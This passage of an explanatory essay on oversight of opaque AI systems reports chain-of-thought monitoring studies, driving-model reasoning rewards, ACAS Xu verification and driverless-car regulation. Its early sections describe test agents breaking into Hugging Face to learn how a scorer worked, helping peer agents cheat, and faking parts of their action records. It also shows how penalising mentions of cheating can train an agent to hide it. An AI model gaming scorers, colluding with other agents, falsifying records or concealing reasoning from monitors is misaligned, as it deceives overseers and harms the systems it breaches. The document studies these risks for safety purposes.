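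METR also had another language model read the reasoning, without seeing any clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the first model had, and 99% when the clue was so easy that the first model didn't need to write about it. It also falsely flagged 3.8% of runs without a clue. At these rates, if a company's agents cheated once in 1,000 tasks, 100,000 tasks would produce about 99 correct alarms and 3,800 false ones. Such a detector could be used to choose which cases a person should review, but its alarms alone couldn't justify blaming an agent.

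These experiments support the claim that hard reasoning tends to leave readable traces. However, METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and the models date from 2025. Korbak and colleagues add that a model could write only the innocent part of its reasoning, and that some harmful acts need little reasoning. For example, an agent may delete the wrong folder without much thought.

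### Reading the agents' reasons after a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Records of their actions could show what the agents did but left their purpose uncertain. They might have been trying to get the answers to their test, for example, or to gain access for its own sake.

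Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records that included the agents' full chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They recognised that the break-in was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the other agents' efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

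This is useful to an engineer trying to prevent a repeat. If the agents had wanted stolen answers, the first remedy might have been to protect the answers better. Given the motives METR describes, the engineer also has reason to look at the impossible tasks and the agents' readiness to follow one another.

In one respect, the reasoning was better evidence than the record of actions. About 7% of the agents had faked small parts of that record but didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but raises the possibility that the agents learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them.

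An agent's stated motive can still be incomplete. The models in Young's study were worst at acknowledging the influence of other people's opinions and of their own supposed past answers. If these agents were similar, pressure from other agents may have influenced them more than their written reasoning suggests. Investigators could have tested this by running an agent again without the others' messages, as engineers can replay a crash with one object removed. But OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, and METR couldn't query it.

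There was also too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR warns that its account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable as a result. Outsiders can check very little of it, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning to protect its intellectual property.

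### A car that writes a reason before it steers

A driving computer has much less time to write than a software agent. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chip maker Nvidia that writes a short reason and then plans the car's path for about the next six seconds. In one example, it wrote that the car was moving to the right to avoid construction barriers.

To teach the model to do this, Nvidia prepared 700,000 video clips with reasons attached. Human annotators or a language model looked for causes in the first two seconds of a clip, then used the next six to see what the car did. An observer therefore supplied each reason after seeing the outcome. This resembles the rationalization that Páez criticised, except that the trained model writes its reason before it plans the path.

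The text also has less control over the car than it appears to. The part of the model that plans the path receives information from the written reason but also directly from the camera images, so it could plan the path without using the reason at all. In Motional's car, by contrast, the named concepts were the only input to the final score.

To find out whether writing reasons improved the driving, Nvidia compared versions of a small model on difficult scenes. Each version proposed six paths, and Nvidia measured the average distance between the best of them and the path the recorded car had taken. This error was 0.994 metres for a version that only planned paths, 0.928 for one that also named its actions, such as "steer left", but gave no reasons, and 0.868 for one that wrote reasons first. Naming actions therefore achieved just over half of the improvement without any reasons. On ordinary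 scenes, the error of the version with reasons was only 4 cm smaller than that of the version that only planned paths.

Nvidia also let the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. The version that gave reasons left the road in 11% of scenarios, compared with 17% for the version that didn't. It had a close encounter in 3% of scenarios, compared with 4%, which Nvidia presents as a 25% reduction. But the margins of error on those figures were two and three percentage points, and the difference amounts to less than one scenario out of 75. When Nvidia left out close encounters that weren't the car's fault, both versions drove about the same distance between incidents, 0.87 km with reasons and 0.86 km without them.

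The version with reasons probably planned better in difficult scenes and left the road less often, but these comparisons can't show that the content of the reasons caused the improvement. Training with reasons gave the model extra information about each clip, and writing them gave it extra computing time. A more direct test would use Lanham and colleagues' method to replace "moving right to avoid the barriers" with a reason from another scene and check whether the planned path changes.

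Writing out the reasons takes up 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model takes for each decision. A car at 30 mph travels nearly a metre in those 70 milliseconds. The reasons are also short, at about 40 words or parts of words, so they can include only a few causes.

### Rewarding reasons that look good

After this training, the model's reasons and actions often disagreed. In one example, the model correctly wrote that the car should stop and then move off, but the path it planned stopped halfway and never continued. Nvidia trained the model further with up to three rewards. For the first, another AI model graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. For the second, a simple program checked whether the planned path matched the behaviour the model had described. The third rewarded safe driving.

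| Rewards used | Grade for reasons | Agreement with actions | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only good reasons, the grade for the reasons rose by nearly half, but their agreement with the car's actions fell. A passenger reading the improved text would have thought better of the car, even though it did what it said less often. Adding a second reward, for agreement between reasons and actions, raised agreement to 0.85. In the final version, about one reason in six still failed the check, including texts that the checking program couldn't interpret.

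An explanation can also agree with the car's action without being faithful to its cause. If the model writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and the car slows, the program counts a match, even if the car would have slowed without the pedestrian. To test the stated cause, engineers would have to remove the pedestrian from the images and see whether the car still slowed.

With software agents, rewarding the text could do more harm. Suppose a programming agent earns 1 point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and editing the tests always passes. The developers then add a grader that reads the chain of thought and deducts 1 point if it mentions cheating. Honest work still earns 0.4 points on average, while cheating and mentioning it earns 0. Cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so training favours an agent that cheats and writes innocent-looking reasons.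 If the agent can't cheat without writing out a plan, honest work becomes the best option, so the distinction between necessity and propensity matters here too.

Without the extra grader, the agent would still be rewarded for cheating, but it would gain nothing by hiding it. The developers could read about the cheating and fix the tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise advises developers not to train on its scores for how readable and complete a chain of thought is, because measures tend to stop being good measures once they become targets.

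Keeping graders away from the written reasoning may not be enough. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints, but according to Young they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The same network usually writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding answers for looking good may change the reasoning as well. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a badly specified reward can make the reasoning harder to monitor.

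Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that rewarding reasoning could make some models much safer, and that this might justify a small loss of readability. Nvidia's results suggest that such rewards work better when they depend on whether the text matches something outside it. A program can check "slowing down" against a planned path, but it has nothing similar for checking an agent's statement that it wanted to help its peers.

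## An opaque aircraft controller kept inside checked limits

An AI agent's statement about its motives is hard to check, but engineers can sometimes prove what a simpler opaque system will do. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near.

Its developers had a computer work out the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for the certified computers that aircraft carry, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. The 45 networks of an early prototype need less than 3 megabytes. An engineer can look up any entry in the table but can't read the networks that way.

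Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Which network runs depends on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine.

The network then scores five pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed. The others are weak turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns at 3 degrees per second.

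Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is insufficient, because distances and speeds vary continuously and a fault could lie between any two tested cases. The paper instead uses formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a statement holds for every input in a stated range.

### A proof on two units

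Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights. It passes on the result if it is positive and passes on 0 otherwise. A toy network with two such units shows how a proof works. Its only input, *x*, is the distance to the intruder in miles, and its output is the score for "clear of conflict":

*a* = max(0, 10 − *x*)

*b* = max(0, *x* − 8)

score = *a* + *b*

Suppose engineers want to prove that the score is at most 5 whenever the intruder is between 6 and 10 miles away. Tests at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 miles give scores of 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2. These are all within the limit, but the score could still exceed 5 at a distance the engineers didn't test.

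A quick attempt at a proof looks at each unit separately. Unit *a* is never more than 4 and unit *b* is never more than 2, so the score is at most 6. That isn't good enough. It combines the value of *a* at 6 miles with the value of *b* at 10 miles, and the intruder can't be in both places. Splitting the range in two solves the problem:

- From 6 to 8 miles, *b* is 0, so the score is 10 − *x*, which is at most 4.
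- From 8 to 10 miles, both units are on, so the score is (10 − *x*) + (*x* − 8), which is always 2.

The score therefore never exceeds 4 at any distance in the range, so the statement is true. If the engineers had required a score of at most 3, the same method would have found a counterexample, such as an intruder at 6 miles.

Unit *a* needed no split, because 10 − *x* is never negative in this range. Avoiding splits is essential in a real network. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and if every one could be on or off, there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, starts from a trial solution that breaks some of the rules and repairs it step by step. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it several times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

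### What Katz and colleagues proved

One of their statements, which closely resembles the toy example, is that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 when an intruder is at least 55,948 feet away (about 10.6 miles) and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours of computing, and timed out on the other four.

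Another requirement is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching fast. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks it checked meet this requirement.

Reluplex also found a fault in one network. When the previous advice was a weak left turn and there was plenty of time before the aircraft came close in height, the network should have either repeated that advice or declared the aircraft clear of conflict, but for at least one input it did neither. Simulations had already shown the same disagreement with the table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

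None of these proofs explains why a network gives the scores it does. But within the stated range, they are stronger evidence than any number of test flights, because they cover every case. They are therefore the best reply to the objection that an opaque system may fail in conditions nobody tried.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof of this kind covers only how the network responds to the five numbers it receives, not whether those numbers are accurate. If the sensors report an intruder at 60,000 feet when it is really at 6,000, the network can satisfy every proven property and still steer the aircraft into a collision.

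People can also choose the wrong statement to prove. Katz and colleagues expected that, for a distant and slow intruder, "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score of the five possible advisories. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers concluded that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

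That mistake was harmless because the counterexamples drew attention to it. A true statement that matters less than it seems is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to recheck it. The proven limit of 1,500 is an example. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score, so if "clear of conflict" scored 1,450 and a strong left turn scored 1,400, the aircraft would turn even though the "clear of conflict" score was within the limit.

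The proofs' largest limitation is that each covers a single decision, while the system gives new advice every second and each turn changes the next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022) checked whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

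The researchers started from every way the two aircraft could end up within 500 feet of each other at the same height. They then worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether any of these near-collisions could have begun with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings the networks received.

The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. The original, unrounded networks also produced near-collisions from the same starting points. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

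Random testing rarely finds such cases. When the aircraft flew at the same height, Bak and Tran found about 17 near-collisions in every 1.5 million simulations. When the height difference was changing, they found about one in every 21 million.

They did prove one version safe. It rounds its inputs and covers only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 680 to 820 mph. Few drones fly that fast. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original networks could again produce a near-collision.

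These results concern an early prototype, and a system that causes a few collisions may still prevent many more. But the results show that a flight can be dangerous even when dozens of proofs about its individual decisions are correct, much as Waymo's cars had a good average record but still behaved badly around school buses.

### How far verification has come by 2026

Researchers compare their verification programs in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Eleven took part in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The competition still includes the ACAS Xu statements. Some of the original checks took days or never finished, but each program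 now gets 116 seconds per statement.

The networks have also become much larger. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, while the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

The type of network affects how hard it is to verify, as does its size. Transformers are so hard to verify that the competition uses versions shrunk to about 70,000 adjustable numbers. These small versions correctly classify only about 60% of ordinary test images.

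The verification programs make mistakes too. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and the fourth-place program made 94. The runner-up had no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

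For a car or a delivery robot, the more basic obstacle is deciding what to prove. The inputs of ACAS Xu have plain meanings, so an engineer can write "the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away" as a condition on one of them. A camera image is a million pixel brightnesses, and nobody can express "there is a pedestrian in this picture" as a condition on those. Researchers who verify image networks usually prove something narrower, for instance that the network will give a particular picture the same label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Such a proof covers tiny disturbances but doesn't show that the original label was correct.

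### A simple backup for a complex controller

When engineers can't verify a controller, they can put something simpler around it and verify that. They call this runtime assurance, and it has three parts:

1. A complex controller, which may be opaque, runs the machine most of the time.
2. A backup controller does one simple thing, such as braking, and engineers check it thoroughly.
3. A monitor compares the machine's situation with a set limit and hands control to the backup when the machine gets too close to it.

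The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). If the monitor and the backup work, the machine stays within the limit whatever the complex controller does, so nobody has to understand that controller to trust the limit. The separate systems that stopped Motional's robotaxi for the cyclist had this role.

American F-16 fighters use a well-known version of this design. A computer continually calculates whether an automatic climb would still clear the ground ahead, and it takes over just before it would be too late. The complex controller in this case is the pilot, who may have fainted. The computer can save the aircraft without determining why it was diving.

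The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed, but switching too early causes false alarms. Uber delayed emergency braking in Tempe to avoid false alarms, and people may turn off a backup that interrupts too often.

Some machines also have no safe default action. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Flying straight would have been right when the prototype turned back towards the intruder, but fatal in a head-on encounter. ACAS Xu could use the version with rounded inputs only at speeds for which Bak and Tran's proof holds, and otherwise fall back on the table or a remote pilot, but most drones would then never use the networks.

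### A safe following distance

Cars offer a clearer example of a limit. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another car. It assumes a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until its software responds and then brakes only moderately.

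gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* is the speed of the car in front. The response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the greatest acceleration during that time. The car behind will brake at a rate of at least *b*, and the car in front at a rate of at most *B*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², and the two braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s².

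| Step | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind, before it brakes | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 10.4 m |
| Car behind, braking from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² / (2 × 4) | 57.8 m |
| Car in front, braking from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25.0 m |
| Smallest safe gap | 10.4 + 57.8 − 25.0 | about 43 m |

This is close to the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend, which would be 40 metres at this speed. A monitor can do the calculation many times a second and make the car brake whenever the gap gets too small, whatever path an opaque planner has computed.

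The safe gap is calculated exactly, but from numbers that people choose. If they assumed that the car behind could always brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the gap would shrink to about 14 metres. More cars would fit on the road, but each would depend on good tyres and a dry surface, and would have to brake very hard in front of any vehicle following it.

The formula also assumes that the measured gap and both speeds are correct. Suppose the sensors report the speed of the car in front as 20 metres per second when it is 18. The safe gap is then about 48 metres, so a car keeping to 43 is nearly 5 metres too close. In the worst case, it would hit the other car at about 14 mph while obeying the rule. If its software fails to detect the car in front at all, the monitor can't calculate a gap and does nothing.

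Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues knew this and treated errors in perception as a separate problem. One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, such as a radar that measures distance directly, so that an error in the planner's camera software doesn't also affect the monitor. This helps only to the extent that the two sets of sensors fail at different times.

### Moral rules as limits

Some roboticists have tried to build moral rules into machines in the same way. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. It allows the attack only if the robot's orders require it and neither the laws of war nor the rules of engagement prohibit it. In one simulated mission that Arkin and his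 colleagues described in 2009, the governor blocked an attack on enemy fighters because they had gathered in a cemetery.

Alan Winfield, who also proposed the ethical black box, designed a robot that carries a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Before moving, it simulates the results of each possible action and favors those that keep people from harm. Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested this in 2014 with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people about to fall into a hole. The robot reliably blocked a single "person" from falling, but when two were in danger at once, it failed to save either in 14 of 33 trials, often because it kept switching between them.

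Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, argue that people can trust autonomous robots only if they know which ethical principles the robots apply and the robots apply them deterministically and predictably. They therefore see an advantage in written rules over behaviour learned from experience, because people can also use rules to explain a robot's actions afterwards. They admit that rules may conflict, as when keeping a promise to stay silent would mean deceiving someone.

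It is reasonable to ask to know a system's rules, but knowing them doesn't guarantee that people can predict what it will do. Winfield's robot followed a simple principle that its designers had written, and they would still have struggled to say beforehand whom it would save. Deterministic systems can also surprise people. The ACAS Xu networks always give the same advice for the same inputs, yet it took a large computer search to discover that they could turn an aircraft back into danger.

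### Can "do not harm a bystander" be a limit?

Alaieri and Vellino divide a robot's decision into five stages: it obtains information, analyses it, generates possible actions, selects one and carries it out. They think the ethically important stages are generating and selecting the actions. But a robot determines whether something is a bystander when it analyses the information, and in most modern robots an opaque network does this analysis.

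Suppose the network misses one bystander in 1,000, and a perfectly reliable governor blocks every action that would hurt a bystander the network detects. In 100,000 encounters, 100 people would get no protection. Stricter rules wouldn't change that number, because the governor can only apply them to people the network detects. Like the nuclear rover's explanation, the governor's ("no bystander was in range") would accurately give the reason for its choice, even though a bystander was there.

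Formal verification can't close this gap as long as nobody can define a bystander in terms of pixels. Engineers can instead replace the rule with one that doesn't require the robot to recognise people. A factory can surround a robot arm with a laser scanner that cuts the power when anything comes within two metres. The scanner doesn't distinguish a worker from a cardboard box, so the arm will sometimes stop for a box. A delivery robot that followed this rule on a busy pavement would hardly ever move, but a low top speed and a light, padded body would limit the harm from a collision even if the robot detected nothing.

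So the rule "do not harm a bystander" can become a checked limit if a crude physical measurement can stand in for "bystander" and people accept the needless stops this causes. Otherwise it remains a goal that the robot meets only as often as its network recognises people.

Weapons are the hardest case because replacing the real rule with a crude one defeats their purpose. A rule against firing at anything warm would protect every civilian but make the weapon useless. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing, such as surrendering, which a range finder can't measure. Arkin's governor could apply its cemetery rule because a map shows where cemeteries are, but it had no such map of civilians.

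Limits on area and time restrict where and when a weapon may fire, but not whom it hits there. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the law of weapons, wants more than such limits. It argues that opacity makes it harder for users to predict what a weapon will do and harder to hold anybody accountable. In its view, a legal requirement of "explicability" would prohibit some ways of building weapons and give officials a basis for examining the rest before use.

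### Robbins's case for limits instead of explanations

The philosopher Scott Robbins doubts that explanations of opaque systems can serve the moral purposes people expect them to. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), he considers post hoc explanations of single outputs and divides the outputs into those that people can check and those that they can't.

If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. The biopsy gives the doctor control over the diagnosis, and an explanation that mentions the mole's edges adds nothing of moral importance. When a program picks a candidate as the best for a job, people do need to know the reasons for the choice, because a rejected candidate might have done better and no test can show that the program was right. But a tool that explains the choice afterward is itself opaque. Robbins compares it to an outside committee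 that guesses at a hiring committee's reasons without speaking to its members. He recommends avoiding black boxes in such cases.

An argument he made earlier, in 2019, supports the same conclusion. To judge whether a machine's reasons are acceptable, people need to know which reasons would be acceptable. If they know that, he argues, they could write those reasons into an ordinary program and wouldn't need an opaque one.

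Robbins set out his alternative in *AI and the Path to Envelopment* (2020). An envelope is an environment built so that a machine can do its job there without hurting anyone. A dishwasher is the simplest example, since it works inside a closed box and doesn't need to understand kitchens. Robbins says that to build an envelope around an opaque system, people need to know its training data, inputs, possible outputs, function and the boundaries it will operate within, but not how it gets from input to output. Legal limits on where a driverless car may drive follow a similar idea.

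One advantage of the proposal is that an inspector can check a list of inputs or a map of permitted streets, whereas nobody may be able to check whether an explanation is faithful. The proposal also works before anything goes wrong. It is stricter than it sounds, because it would keep opaque systems out of hiring and other judgements that nobody can verify.

ACAS Xu shows that a well-defined operating envelope doesn't guarantee safety. The prototype has five known inputs, five permitted outputs, a clear function, stated ranges of speed and distance, and training data in the form of a table. It would be hard to find a learned system with a better-defined envelope, yet the prototype could still cause a near-collision inside those limits. Every turn it can advise is harmless at some moments and disastrous at others, so a list of permitted outputs can't make it safe. Waymo's cars likewise committed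 their school bus violations on permitted roads in ordinary conditions.

As with the AI surgeon's cuts, checking an output helps only if the check comes in time. The only complete check on a turn in mid-air is to see whether the aircraft collide, and that comes too late to prevent a collision.

Robbins also seems to go too far when he argues that nobody can tell whether a post hoc explanation is accurate. He compares such an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody speaks. But engineers can test the explanation, as with the darkened strip of asphalt. His argument is more convincing for a loan officer or a patient, who has no way to run that test.

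He accepts that explanations can be useful for knowledge, such as when they suggest a feature of skin cancer that researchers hadn't considered. In engineering, such knowledge can save lives. In one of Bak and Tran's near-collisions, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the aircraft met. The switch came just as the intruder was passing directly behind, when the number for its direction jumped from −180 degrees to +180 degrees although the direction had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the near-collision. Engineers who know this can encode the direction in a form that doesn't jump, then run the search again.

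## What European law asks of driverless cars and of credit decisions

European law controls driverless cars mainly through tests and external limits, but it gives people a right to reasons when a computer refuses them credit. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules under which national authorities approve automated driving systems. An authority examines one design and, once it approves that design, the maker can sell copies of it. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves.

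The leading case on credit decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), about a customer in Austria who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score.

### What the maker of a driverless car has to show

The maker first declares the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the car may drive itself, including the weather, light, types of road and, where relevant, the area. The car has to detect when it reaches the limits of these conditions and then stop safely. A car approved only for dry weather must therefore detect that it has started to rain. If it relies on an opaque network to do this, the limit works only when the network is right, as with the rule about bystanders.

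Within those conditions, the car must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning it must be no more dangerous than a human-driven vehicle doing comparable work. The regulation suggests a rough target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. By their formula, proving it would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than two years for 1,500 cars driving day and night. The regulation doesn't require this proof. A maker may even choose a different measure if it can justify it, and most of the evidence comes from scenarios.

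The maker must also show that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver, both on average and in each scenario that matters for safety. This is a sensible way to address problems like the one with Waymo's school buses, where a good average hid a repeated fault. But it protects people only in scenarios that somebody has thought of. The regulation's list includes animals, shopping carts and pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's software in Tempe had no goal for such pedestrians.

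Some of the requirements are exact. If a cyclist swerves into the car's lane, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

*v* / 2*b* + *r* + *t* / 2

Here *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the cyclist, *b* is its braking rate (6 m/s²), *r* is the time it needs to start braking (0.1 seconds), and *t* is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the result is 0.94 seconds, in which the car would close a gap of just under 8 metres. The car must miss a cyclist who swerves in 10 metres ahead, provided that the cyclist was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Under the regulation, a collision may be unavoidable if the cyclist swerves in 5 metres ahead.

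An examiner can apply this rule without knowing anything about the car's planner, and the same is true of the rule for pedestrians crossing the road. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses at walking pace in plain view. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

The authority must carry out or watch a minimum set of tests, on a track and on real roads, and can't approve a car from simulations alone. In one test, the car must not brake hard for a harmless object such as a manhole cover. The tests must also confirm that the car "does not show unpredictable behaviour". The regulation doesn't define this phrase, although an engineer and a cyclist may expect different behaviour from the same car.

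No authority can test a car in every combination of speed, weather and traffic. The maker has to persuade the authority with documents that the car will drive safely in the untested conditions.

### Explanations for the authority

Those documents contain a good deal of explanation. The maker must describe the car's functions, software architecture and backup systems, and list every input and how each one affects the car's behaviour.

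Uber could have met the last requirement fairly easily for the staged software in its Tempe car. For an end-to-end model, nobody could honestly describe how each of a million pixels affects the steering. The maker might instead list "front camera" as a single input and say that it affects everything the car does, which would be true but useless.

The authority checks whether the argument for the car's safety is "understandable and logical". A manufacturer can make such an argument for an opaque planner by citing test results, a checked backup system and limits on where the car drives. The regulation therefore seems to allow opaque networks as long as the safety argument is understandable.

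The authority also audits the company's safety management, meaning how it finds hazards, trains staff, handles faults and releases updates. A certificate lasts at most three years. The audit partly makes up for the fact that a driving record covers only older software, because it examines how the company produces new versions. However, Waymo also had a release process, and it did not stop the faulty version of September 2025.

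Passengers get much less information. The car must warn them of dangers and give them a way to make it stop, but the regulation gives them no right to ask why the car did something.

### Records and reports after approval

The car must record seventeen kinds of event, including the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a collision and a request to a remote operator. Each entry contains the time, the place, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for the event.

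At Tempe, such a recorder would have stored the emergency and the collision, but it would not have had to store the system's changing classifications of Elaine Herzberg, which were the most useful evidence about the software. The recorded times need to be accurate only to within a second, although the investigators worked in tenths of a second. The regulation also sets no standard for how closely the recorded reason must match what happened inside the software, so "pedestrian ahead" might comply even if the planner had reacted to something else. A careful company would record more than this minimum.

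After approval, the maker must report serious collisions immediately. It has a month to report some other problems, such as a car driving outside its permitted conditions or failing to reach a safe stop. A yearly report gives totals per hour or per kilometre.

Waymo's school bus violations injured nobody, so a European maker would not have had to report them immediately. If they revealed a newly discovered and significant safety problem that posed an unreasonable risk, the maker would have had to report, within a month, the software change that corrected it. Children's safety would have depended on the company's own judgement of how serious the problem was.

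These reports go to the authorities and the European Commission. ETSC complains in *OPINION: Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that European authorities receive reports of failures and near-collisions in driver-assistance systems but keep them from researchers and the public. With driverless cars, European authorities will know about crashes and how far the cars have driven, but outside researchers may likewise not see either figure. In the United States, outside researchers can read the crash reports but don't know how far most companies' cars have driven.

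### A laboratory on the road

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the 2022 regulation leaves the uncertainty about these cars unresolved and manages it after they go on sale. Burrell identified three sources of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity. Eriksson adds a fourth, which is that some behaviour emerges only when a machine operates in an open, physical environment. Even an engineer who could read every number in the network would not know everything that a street might contain.

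Eriksson identifies three ways regulators have responded. They limit where the cars may drive, test how the whole system behaves instead of examining how its components work, and move part of the assessment onto public roads and into the period after approval. He argues that this has made the public subjects in an experiment that continues after the cars go on sale.

The regulation's text partly supports him. A maker that replaces the official test values with its own must back its assumptions with data from cars in service. When an authority approves a car, it accepts the remaining risk for the launch, but the maker stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

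Whether this is objectionable depends on the alternatives. Regulators also watch for side effects after they approve a drug, and Kalra and Paddock showed that test drives alone can't establish how often a car will kill someone. The word "experiment" fits rare faults better than ordinary hazards, since a car must pass its tests before anyone can buy it. But patients in a drug trial agree to take part and can leave, while a cyclist beside a driverless van has no such choice and may never see the results. Publishing the yearly reports would answer part of this objection, even if the networks remained just as hard to interpret.

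Since 2022, the EU has also capped registrations of driverless vehicles at 1,500 of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. The rules for road driving make an allowance for those that appear late, but the rules for self-parking cars do not.

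The maker declares the smallest road user its parking system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size. This is the weak point, because if the maker declared something the size of a ten-year-old, the tests wouldn't show whether the car stops for a crawling toddler. The 2022 regulation already calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks, and the authority can demand extra tests, but someone would first have to notice that the declared size was too large.

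Even an approved car may be barred from the roads in some member states. Member states still write their own traffic rules, and few allow highly automated vehicles on their roads, according to a reply to a member of the European Parliament in EFA's *MEP Question* (2026).

### The UN's rules and Britain's careful driver

The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They resemble the European rules. They require audited safety management, credible tests, monitoring after sale and a data recorder, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The car must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

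The Straits Times reports that the rules take effect in January 2027, while WAM expected them to start about a month after adoption. The dates may differ because the UN forum adopts technical rules for new vehicles under two treaties with different procedures. Countries may also add their own requirements. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says China is writing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements.

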